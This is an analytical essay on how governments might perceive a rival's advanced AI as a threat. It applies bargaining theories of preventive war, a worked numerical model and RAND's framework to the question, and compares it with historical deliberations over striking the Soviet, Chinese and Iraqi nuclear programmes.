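# How governments would perceive a rival's advanced AI: lessons from nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and military computing

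## The question, and why states sometimes attack a rising rival

In the study of international relations, threat perception is what leaders believe a rival can do and intends to do, whether or not they are right. A state responds to a rival's new technology based on these beliefs. American officials in the 1940s had to judge what a Soviet atomic bomb would mean for the United States, and Soviet officers later had to do the same for American military computers. Governments now have to make a similar judgement about advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in most cognitive work.

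Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher bar, measuring AGI against the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This is close to the definition in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a scheme in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Superintelligence could follow soon after AGI. If AI systems do AI research, each generation may speed up the development of the next, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents.

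### A threat to survival, or more computing

A government could see a rival's progress in AI as a threat to its survival because the rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists some ways this could happen. The leading state might outgrow the rest of the world's economy, invent and deploy new weapons, or undermine other states' second-strike capability, meaning their ability to absorb a nuclear attack and answer with a devastating one. The essay gives a state that develops superintelligence alone a better than even chance of gaining such an advantage, though this is the writer's hunch and isn't based on a calculation. A government that shared the hunch would start to consider sabotage, cyberattack or bombing,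 and it would feel hurried because it would lose the chance to act once the rival pulled ahead.

The other reading treats AI as a further advance in computing. Computing is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. It spreads through the whole economy, and its military effects come slowly and from many uses. A rival's strong model would then resemble a better microchip, unwelcome but possible to copy. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' argument that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. A government that saw AI this way would imitate, spy, recruit and spend, and would have little reason to bomb its rival.

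The economic record favours the computing reading. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) observes that large and rapid shifts in economic power are exceedingly rare. Believers in superintelligence reply that nothing in that record resembles it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. The survey does not show what heads of government, who would order an attack, expect.

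### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes pre-emptive attacks from preventive ones. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first rather than second. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A state attacks preventively when the threat is further off, but it expects the balance of power to worsen and would rather fight sooner than later. RAND counts Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive. International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence but usually rejects a preventive one.

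Politicians and essayists blur preemption and prevention. The American National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both, and the LessWrong essay speaks of "pre-emptive war" to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, which is prevention in RAND's sense. An attack on an AI project would nearly always be preventive, since training a model is far from launching an attack. The distinction could become less clear if leaders thought a rival was days from a capability that would disarm them. They might then sincerely describe sabotage as pre-emption.

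Leaders who want a preventive war can also arrange the occasion for it. The political scientist Levy gives the example of 1914, when German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

### The commitment problem

Fear of decline does not by itself explain why states fight instead of settling. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that war is destructive and both sides know this beforehand, so some division of what they dispute should leave each better off than fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, the stronger would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would destroy a tenth of the territory's value. If they fight, the stronger state expects 0.54 and the weaker 0.36. If they keep the peace, they can share the remaining 0.10, so any settlement that gives the stronger state between 0.54 and 0.64 is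 better for both than war.

Fearon accepts two main answers. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and good reason to lie about it, so they may misjudge what the other side would accept. The second is a commitment problem, in which both states prefer some settlement to war but at least one would have an incentive to break it later. He argues that preventive war between rational states comes from a commitment problem, and that the growth of a rival's power is not enough on its own to cause it.

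*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how an expected shift in power can cause war. To avoid an attack now, a weak state that expects to grow strong must offer its stronger neighbour at least as much as the neighbour could secure by fighting. If what it can hand over today is not enough, it must also promise future concessions. But once it is strong it will want to renegotiate, and no authority above states can hold it to its promise. The neighbour foresees this and fights while it still has the better odds. This can happen even when both sides are rational and each knows exactly how strong the other is.

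Powell's general condition is that war follows when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, the amount that peace saves. In the preventive case, if states care a good deal about the future, the declining state attacks when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive a war, exceeds the share that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a quarter, the fall must exceed 33 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make attack worthwhile.

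The same reasoning applies to pre-emption. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the opponent. Powell finds that negotiations break down when the advantage of striking first exceeds the same threshold.

He also discusses disputes over things that are themselves sources of strength, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A series of small concessions in such disputes need not end in war, but a concession that suddenly tips the military balance can. Levy similarly argues that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke an attack when they cross an important threshold, of which the nuclear threshold is the clearest case. Whether AI has any such threshold is a large part of the disagreement between the survival reading and the computing reading.

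*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that superintelligence would be an extreme case of the commitment problem. States that break treaties ordinarily risk sanctions and isolation, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition be beyond such punishment, so nothing would hold it to its earlier promises. The essay adds that other countries would not object to a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee that it would share the gains and leave them alone, but the rival cannot guarantee this.

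### A worked example

In a small model, a declining state and a rising one contest a prize worth 1 in total. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 later, and fighting reduces its payoff by c. The declining state weights the future by d = 0.9, so a tenth of the prize's value belongs to the present and nine tenths to the period after the shift in power.

War now settles the matter for good and is worth p1 − c to the declining state. Peace is worth at most (1 − d) + d × max(0, p2 − c). The term (1 − d) is the value of the whole present, which is the most the rising state can concede today. Later it will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting, p2 − c, or nothing if that is negative.

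| Situation | p1 | p2 | c | War now | Peace, at most | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep fall, cheap war | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.19 | Attack |
| Slight fall, cheap war | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.505 | Wait |
| Steep fall, nuclear-armed rival | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.10 | Wait |

A state facing a steep fall and a war that would do it little damage does much better by attacking. A state facing a slight fall narrowly prefers to wait, but it would attack if its later chance of winning dropped by six points, to about 0.54. The model seems to make states too quick to attack because it assumes the rising state takes every gain from peace once it is strong. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and keeps those gains, so it takes a larger fall to start a war. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the declining state accepts even a ruinous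 loss of position, because war would ruin it sooner. With these numbers, a state facing a steep fall attacks as long as the damage it expects from war is below 0.5.

Now suppose the leader no longer knows what is coming. War costs 0.1, and there is a probability q that the leader's chance of winning will drop to 0.2. Otherwise it will stay the same. Peace is worth 0.55 without the drop and 0.19 with it, so on average it is worth 0.55 − 0.36q. War is still worth 0.50, so attacking is the better choice once q exceeds about 14 per cent.

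A leader could therefore think the survival reading of a rival's AI is probably wrong and still attack because of it. The result depends heavily on the size of the feared drop. If the worst case were a fall to 0.4, q would have to reach about 28 per cent before the leader would attack. If the loss from war is 0.6, as with a nuclear-armed rival, no value of q is high enough.

### What the model leaves out

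The biggest omission is that an attack may fail or only delay the rival. War in the example is a single gamble that settles everything, but a raid on a laboratory or data centre settles little. A limited strike might lose the attacker 0.1, win no part of the prize and at best prevent the fall to 0.2. Success would then be worth 0.36, the difference in value between the futures with and without the fall. The strike's expected benefit is 0.36 multiplied by both the probability that the fall would otherwise happen and the probability that the strike works. If the fall is otherwise certain, the strike is worthwhile only if its chance of working is above 28 per cent. If the leader thinks the fall is 50 per cent likely, that chance must be above 56 per cent.

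Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem it starts from. If the defeated state can recover, the problem comes back. This objection applies strongly to AI, because bombs can wreck a data centre while the engineers, the methods and a copy of the model survive somewhere else.

A state's decision to attack also depends on how it expects the war to go, which a single estimate of losses can't fully capture. Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examines why some of twelve shifts in power among great powers between 1860 and 1945 led to war and others passed peacefully. The declining state's military strategy predicted the outcome in most of them. Declining states tended to fight if they planned a war of manoeuvre and to let the shift happen if they expected a war of attrition. Twelve cases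 is a small sample, and a state already inclined to attack may choose its strategy to suit. Still, the pattern is consistent with the idea that leaders are more likely to attack when they expect to win quickly and with few losses. Political consequences can also deter an attack. RAND cites Israel's decision in October 1973 not to strike Egypt first, because the diplomatic harm of doing so outweighed a considerable military advantage.

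The formula also sets the worst outcome at zero, because it assumes that a stronger rival can do no more than take the whole prize. The survival reading rejects this assumption. Suppose leaders value subjection at −0.3, whether it follows a lost war or a rival's peaceful rise. In the nuclear case, war is then worth −0.12 and peace at most −0.17, so the state that waited before now attacks, with the same weapons and odds, because its leaders have changed their beliefs about what defeat would mean.

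Finally, the model offers only war or acquiescence, although states have many options in between. The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the American and Chinese race to AGI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. If the game is played once, it ends in mutual sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would yield the highest growth. Real rivals interact repeatedly, so each has something to lose by defecting.

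### Burdette and Demelash's framework

RAND published the fullest application of this theory to AI, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash (2025) first presented it in a May 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Clark (2025) quotes the RAND version at length, including its four variables, in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

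The first factor is the expected shift in the balance of power. According to the RAND analysis, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last. An attack is less likely if AI spreads gradually through the economy and the armed forces because, as Clark argues, states that are behind may then feel they have time to catch up. The survival reading corresponds, in effect, to the first case and the computing reading to the second.

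The next question is how effective preventive strategies would be. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would work. Physical strikes might be more effective if developing AGI depends on a handful of giant data centres, which is why the RAND version recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant ones. But by the same closing-window logic, a rival that sees the hardening begin has a reason to strike before it is finished.

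Preventive strategies are risky because the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something seemingly harmless. But they add that a state might run the risk, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if the alternative were a rival gaining a decisive advantage.

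The last variable is how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. Conflict here includes both war and the excessive demands that a rival might make once it is stronger. The worked example assumed that a stronger rival would make such demands. Leaders who expected the rival to show restraint would have far less reason to attack, however steep their own decline.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that states are relatively more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. These are informed judgements, not numerical estimates, but the second makes sense under the model. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, has a definite lead to lose, and may have gained the means to make an attack work, while a state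 without it would be attacking based on a forecast.

The risk of a preventive attack therefore depends a good deal on what leaders believe. Clark warns that advisers who persuade a government that AGI will transform the world may also be making such an attack more likely. For now, disbelief probably limits the danger. Rendall and colleagues argue that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They think, however, that an attack would become especially likely if a rival's leading systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

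Satellites can find a rival's data centres and give a fair idea of their capacity, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that they reveal little about the algorithms running inside, and even less if developers keep their best models to themselves. Spies can fill some of the gap. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that American projects will probably lack the security to keep China from following their technical progress.

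Better information about a rival does not necessarily reassure governments, however. Shared knowledge of each side's strength removes one of Fearon's two causes of war, but not the other, the commitment problem. In Powell's reading, Britain went to war in 1939 after it had become more certain about Hitler's aims.

We can compare the historical cases by asking the same few questions about what leaders believed at the time. How large a shift in power did they fear, and how fast did they expect it to be? How much of it could they see? Did they think they could stop it, and what did they expect to lose by trying?

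## The Soviet and Chinese atomic bombs: attacks considered and rejected, 1945–1969

American leaders knew in 1945 that the Soviet Union would eventually build an atomic bomb, and some of them wanted to prevent it by force. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration had a similar debate about China. In 1969, when China already had the bomb, Soviet officials hinted at a strike on its nuclear sites. None of these attacks took place, though the reasons differed.

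### The case for preventive war

The earliest advocates of an attack were mostly military men, many of them from the air force. In September 1945, according to RAND, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, endorsed a memorandum that called for prompt military action abroad if an enemy appeared to be preparing for war. That same month General Leslie Groves of the army, wartime head of the American bomb project, told *The New York Times* that the United States should consider attacking Soviet research facilities if Moscow refused international control of atomic weapons. General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces said early in 1946 that the only defence against the bomb was to "hit it before it starts". In 1948 the faculty and students of the Air War College concluded that only a military attack, made before the Soviets had atomic weapons, would ultimately keep the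 country safe. As RAND notes, everyone in Washington knew that air force officers stood to gain from a strategy built on bombers.

Some civilians agreed. Winston Churchill and William Bullitt, a former ambassador to Moscow, were among the most hawkish. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the American monopoly to make Moscow accept international control. Supporters of such pressure often added that if it led to war, it was better to fight before the Soviets had atomic weapons.

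The advocates of attack most feared that an enemy would strike first. After watching the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll, a board of senior officers reported that atomic bombs, used with other weapons of mass destruction, could depopulate vast areas. It wanted Congress to redefine aggression so that American forces could act before an enemy did. The advocates also assumed that Moscow was bound to attack once it was strong enough, and that waiting would only give it time to prepare.

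### A test nobody expected so soon

The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949. That July, American intelligence had put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953, and the CIA repeated those dates on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion. Groves's 1945 estimate of fifteen or twenty years was even further off. Analysts had underestimated how much uranium the Soviets could find, and they didn't know how much spies inside the American project had given away.

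The air force was more successful at detection. In 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, had assigned it to watch for foreign atomic tests. On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filter papers. Further flights collected more, and chemists used the decay of the fission products to estimate when the explosion had happened. A panel of scientists confirmed the finding, and President Truman announced it on 23 September.

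The Americans could detect a nuclear explosion quite well, but they could not see the programme that led to it. An attack to prevent the Soviet bomb would have had to come by the summer of 1949, when the official estimate still put the bomb about four years away.

RAND finds no sign that calls for preventive attack increased immediately after the Soviet test ended the American monopoly. Truman ordered more fission bombs, approved work on the hydrogen bomb and asked for a review of strategy, which became the policy paper NSC-68. Its chief drafter, Paul Nitze of the State Department, thought war considerably more likely in early 1950 than he had the previous autumn, according to the chapter *NSC-68* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. NSC-68 described a Soviet Union driven by a "new fanatic faith" and trying to impose its authority on the rest of the world, but it rejected preventive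 war.

### Why Truman and Eisenhower refused

NSC-68 gave practical and moral reasons for rejecting an attack on the Soviet Union. An atomic attack would be a powerful blow, but it probably wouldn't make the Kremlin surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most or all of Eurasia. Many people, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a tolerable international order afterwards.

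The military estimates behind this were discouraging. The United States had two atomic weapons at the end of 1945, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. It relied largely on pre-war maps and captured German information for targeting. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon judged that the planned offensive would cause 6 to 8 million casualties and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee expected that the offensive would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor seriously slow its advance into Western Europe, and that it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight.

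The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 revived the argument. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told a crowd in Boston that the United States should become the first "aggressor for peace". General Orvil Anderson, commander of the Air University, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to. Stuart Symington, a former air force secretary, sent Truman a plan that included bombing the Soviet Union with atomic weapons if Moscow entered a wider war with China. Truman rebuked Matthews, had Anderson removed from his post and told Symington that the memo was "malarky". But his diary shows that he also considered ending the war by giving Stalin a nuclear ultimatum.

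Eisenhower took the question more seriously. A Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 prompted him to write to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterrence, if it continued indefinitely, might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. Americans would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment they could choose. In May 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on a paper that proposed deliberately provoking war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a real menace. He returned to the subject in the National Security Council that June and said that he had never raised it facetiously.

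In January 1955 Eisenhower approved NSC 5501, a policy paper that said the United States and its allies must reject preventive war and acts meant to provoke war. By then the American arsenal had grown to about 2,000 bombs, against a Soviet stockpile estimated at 190 to 426. Even so, a study finished that February concluded that an attack might not neutralise the Soviet atomic force. It estimated that the attack would cause 60 million deaths and that Soviet forces might still fight on for months.

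Neither Truman nor Eisenhower ruled out pre-emption. NSC-68 called for American forces to be ready to strike, if possible, before a Soviet attack landed. Eisenhower told the Joint Chiefs in 1956 that he would launch the bombers as soon as he learned that Russian troops were moving.

RAND concludes that moral objections were the main reason the United States did not start a preventive war. So many policymakers and voters thought such a war wrong, and foreign to American tradition, that it never became a serious option. Polls support this. In 1954 Gallup asked whether the country should go to war with Russia while it still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 75 per cent of respondents disagreed. The army chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, called the study group's proposal abhorrent in a private memorandum, so not all the moral language was meant for the public. RAND also points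 out that most opponents of preventive war could not have based their case on American weakness, because secrecy hid it from them. Some generals knew of the weakness and advocated war anyway.

Morality is a less convincing explanation of Eisenhower's decision. In a letter to Dulles, he suggested that a first strike might be a moral duty. The objections he gave his advisers were about what would follow a victory. He said the United States would lack the resources to occupy the defeated countries, and that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. Moral feeling probably kept the idea on the margins of politics, while the expected aftermath of victory kept Eisenhower, who was willing to discuss it, from going further.

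Historians also disagree about how marginal preventive-war thinking was. RAND describes its advocates as a small minority and thinks it almost certain that Eisenhower never came close to adopting their view. Marc Trachtenberg, in his article *A "Wasting Asset"*, finds such thinking surprisingly widespread in the government between 1945 and 1954 and takes Eisenhower's remarks as evidence of real interest. The records may understate that interest, since Gentile observes that American leaders were often cryptic when they advocated preventive war, because attacking first offended a powerful national ideal.

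### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

Mao Zedong decided to build a bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The fullest account of Washington's response is Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), which draws on declassified American documents. They write that Mao wanted only a modest force and thought even a few weapons would raise China's standing.

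President Kennedy expected much worse. One adviser recalled that he thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 he told the National Security Council that the Chinese would be America's main antagonists from the late 1960s onwards. He also told a French minister that the Chinese would be willing to sacrifice hundreds of millions of their own people, which suggested to him that deterrence might not work on Mao as it had on Soviet leaders. Planning for an attack began before anyone had given him a thorough analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change.

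In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a report listing possible measures, including sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by Chinese Nationalist forces from Taiwan, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air strikes on China's nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear strike on a single target. In the covering note, the air force general Curtis LeMay called overt force unrealistic. If the United States acted alone, it risked retaliation and escalation. According to the report, Soviet cooperation might determine whether the result was a wider war or quick Chinese acquiescence.

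This seemed possible because Moscow and Beijing were quarrelling openly and the Soviets had stopped helping the Chinese programme. In May 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to discuss the subject privately. Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan to give West Germany a part in a NATO missile force. Kennedy was apparently willing to give up that plan in return for Soviet help against China, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected.

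In July Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban. Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme himself, or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that China would take years to become a nuclear power, and that a country with the bomb would show more restraint, because those without it shouted loudest. He also had political reasons to refuse, since a Chinese delegation had just been in Moscow for bitter talks and he could hardly plan with the Americans to attack a fellow communist state.

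American officials carried on without him. At the end of July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to hit the Chinese plants with conventional bombs. The Chiefs replied in December that this was feasible but would take many sorties, and they recommended looking at nuclear weapons as well. Meanwhile, in September, Chiang Ching-kuo, son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington and proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another operation based on hope, like the failed 1961 landing at Cuba's Bay of Pigs. The two governments agreed to set up a joint group to study raids, but its records remain closed.

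### The wrong reactor

American intelligence on China was much better than it had been on the Soviet Union in 1949. Nationalist pilots flew U-2 spy planes from Taiwan, and satellites photographed places the planes could hardly reach. Analysts could find buildings but often misjudged what was happening inside them.

American intelligence analysts assumed that China would use plutonium for its first bomb, as the other nuclear powers had. When a U-2 photographed a heavily guarded uranium-processing plant at Baotou in March 1963, they mistook it for a plutonium reactor. They knew about the enrichment plant at Lanzhou but estimated that it had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964.

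These errors also affected the CIA's estimate of when China would test. In August 1964 satellite photographs of Lop Nur, in China's western desert, showed a tower and instruments that could be ready for a test within two months. The CIA still predicted a test after the end of the year, because it estimated that the supposed reactor could not yet have made enough plutonium. China tested on 16 October. Aircraft collected the debris, and American scientists were startled to find uranium in it.

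A raid in 1963 or 1964 might well have attacked Baotou first. It would have caused damage and perhaps delay, but Lanzhou would have gone on enriching uranium. The previous section's model treated the chance that a strike works as a single number. The planners would have put that number too high because they had misunderstood the role of Baotou, one of their main targets.

### A smaller threat than Kennedy feared

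Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's policy planning staff, wrote the study of a Chinese bomb's likely effects that Kennedy had lacked. The October 1963 version ran to about 100 pages and had broad agreement from officials in several departments and the CIA. Johnson argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future, because American forces could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. Even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry", according to passages quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). He expected the same military problems as before, such as border fighting and support for revolutionaries.

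Robert Johnson interpreted Chinese motives very differently than the president did. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, Johnson's study described the bomb's direct military value to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory. Johnson still expected political trouble, because China's neighbours might lose confidence in American protection. He proposed reassuring them, backed by enough conventional force to respond quickly.

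In April 1964 Robert Johnson finished a second study, this time of the attack itself. He thought destroying the plants would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But the Americans might not have found all the plants, and a successful attack would gain only four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He concluded that the threat was not serious enough to justify great political damage or high military risks.

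Henry Rowan of the Defense Department thought this far too optimistic. In September 1964 he argued that the Soviet arsenal had also started small and had reshaped American policy within fifteen years. He warned that China could have a crude intercontinental missile in another fifteen years, that India might follow it, and that Beijing might share its technology. He proposed a limited conventional air attack on two key installations to set the programme back two to five years. Robert Johnson replied that American superiority would deter China in any case and that a single attack would not be enough.

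Rowan's forecasts were fairly accurate. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and China tested an intercontinental missile at full range in 1980. But he proposed risking a war for a delay of at most five years, and China did not attack the United States once it had the missile he feared.

### The decision of September 1964

On 15 September Rusk, Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the CIA director, John McCone, met at the State Department and agreed that they would rather let the Chinese test than take unprovoked military action alone. If fighting broke out with China for some other reason, they would reconsider attacking the nuclear plants. They also wanted to ask Moscow again about joint steps, possibly including preventive military action. President Johnson approved all of this the same day, before Rowan made his case.

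Bundy saw Dobrynin ten days later. The ambassador seemed to take the Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against either the Soviet Union or the United States.

The lower estimate of the threat seems to have mattered more than the Soviet refusal to cooperate in the decision not to attack. RAND thinks the failure to win Soviet cooperation was probably the greatest obstacle, and Burr and Richelson write that Moscow's answer effectively settled the matter. But Johnson and his advisers had turned down an attack by the United States alone before they heard from Dobrynin, so his refusal ruled out only a joint attack. Robert Komer, on the National Security Council staff, had told Bundy in November 1963 that there was less reason to attack the Chinese if they were going to stay cautious. Doubts about success and the coming election, in which Johnson was running as the candidate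 of peace, were also reasons not to attack.

Law and morality mattered less in this decision than in the Soviet one. Officials worried about precedent, but mainly because of its consequences. They asked whether an American strike might encourage Egypt to attack Israel's nuclear facilities.

How close Kennedy came to ordering an attack is still in dispute. In 1988 Bundy described the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The documents make it hard to accept that there was no serious planning. The Joint Chiefs wrote a strike plan, and in the autumn of 1963 a Nationalist U-2 tried and failed to fly an infrared camera over Baotou to learn whether the reactor was running, which would have ruled out bombing it. Kennedy's intent is harder to establish. He asked for options and pressed the Soviets for help, but he questioned the one raid that a foreign government offered him,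 and he died before his staff had finished assessing the idea.

The accounts also differ on whether talk of a preventive attack continued after the test. RAND finds that it stopped, while Burr and Richelson find that it continued for some months, though senior officials no longer thought an attack viable unless China first committed some major aggression. In November 1964 McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam and that China's nuclear plants would be worth hitting if heavy bombing of the North began. Johnson did not take up the idea when he escalated the war in 1965.

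### Moscow asks Washington, 1969

Five years after Dobrynin had dismissed the Chinese bomb, the Soviet Union and China were fighting on their border. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and the Soviets hit back there two weeks later. More fighting followed in August on the border of Xinjiang, the region that contains Lop Nur. According to the American record of a lunch in Washington on 18 August, Boris Davydov, a second secretary at the Soviet embassy, asked William Stearman of the State Department what the United States would do if the Soviet Union attacked and destroyed China's nuclear installations.

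Davydov argued that such an attack would remove the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and discredit Mao so badly that his opponents in the army and the party might take over. Soviet leaders feared a hostile neighbour with a very large population, claims on their territory and a leader who spoke lightly of nuclear war. Khrushchev had already threatened China over the border in September 1964, which Burr and Richelson call the first Soviet nuclear threat against China.

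The Soviets probably knew the Chinese plants better than any other outsiders, since their engineers had helped plan some of them before 1960. But an attack had become more dangerous since Kennedy's time. China had tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. Besides destroying the plants, the Soviets would have had to find every usable weapon or accept that one might reach a Soviet city.

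Stearman told Davydov that Washington would view an attack with considerable concern. President Nixon had already surprised his cabinet on 14 August by saying that the Soviet Union was more aggressive than China and that letting China be "smashed" was against American interests. In late August the CIA director, Richard Helms, told journalists that Moscow had been sounding out its East European allies about a strike. On 5 September Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, said in a public speech that the United States would not exploit the quarrel but would be deeply concerned if it grew into a massive breach of the peace. He made no military threat, but the Soviets had learned that they could not count on American approval for an attack, just as Kennedy and Johnson had failed to get Soviet approval for one.

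The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September. Five days later Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist whom Western governments took for a KGB mouthpiece, wrote in a London newspaper that an attack on Lop Nur was possible. In October Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared a surprise strike. Border talks opened in the city on 20 October.

Historians know less about what stopped the Soviets than about what stopped the Americans, because they have no Soviet records comparable to the American ones from the early 1960s. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use very large nuclear weapons against China. In his account, other officers warned that a few bombs could not defeat so large a country and that a bigger attack would bring a general war, and the Politburo was deadlocked.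 He also thought the American attitude had weighed against a strike. Shevchenko was reporting what colleagues had told him, so his account is weak evidence about any particular argument in the Politburo.

Some historians think that Moscow never intended to attack and was using the threat to make Beijing negotiate. Its choice of messengers fits this view, since a junior diplomat and a well-connected journalist could spread alarm without committing the government to anything. The hints also became rarer once talks were under way. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took the danger seriously at the time and still did in his memoirs. Both views could be partly right, because a government can use a threat as pressure before it has decided whether to carry it out. The consequences of an attack and doubts that it would succeed are the most likely reasons for Soviet restraint, and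 there is little sign that law or morality had much influence.

The threats helped bring China into negotiations, but they also gave Mao a strong reason to look for help elsewhere. In July 1971 Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing to arrange a visit by Nixon.

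## Attacks on the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Syria and Iran

The United States decided in 1964 not to bomb China's nuclear plants. Israel faced a similar choice over Iraq in 1980 and decided to attack. It has since bombed a reactor in Syria, and Israel and the United States have together bombed Iran's nuclear sites in two wars. Iraq, Syria and Iran did not have nuclear weapons when they were attacked.

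### The raid on Osirak

Around the end of 1974, Iraq began negotiating with France for a nuclear reactor that could make enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). France instead sold it a research reactor, usually called Osirak, that was much less suited to making plutonium. The reactor was to operate under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. But Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly in 1975 that buying it was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

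Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that an Iraqi bomb would mean the end of Israel. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and the Israelis estimated that Osirak could make about 8 kg of plutonium a year, more than enough for a bomb. After the raid Begin claimed that Saddam would have produced "three, four, five bombs" and caused another Holocaust, as Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

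Israel first tried other ways to stop the project, but none succeeded. *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, written by former State Department official Bennett Ramberg and published by the Arms Control Association, describes them. Israeli diplomats asked France to cancel the sale, and when that failed Israel leaked alarming stories about the reactor to the press. In April 1979 explosions hit the French warehouse where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Unknown killers, presumably Israeli agents, murdered three scientists who worked on the project.

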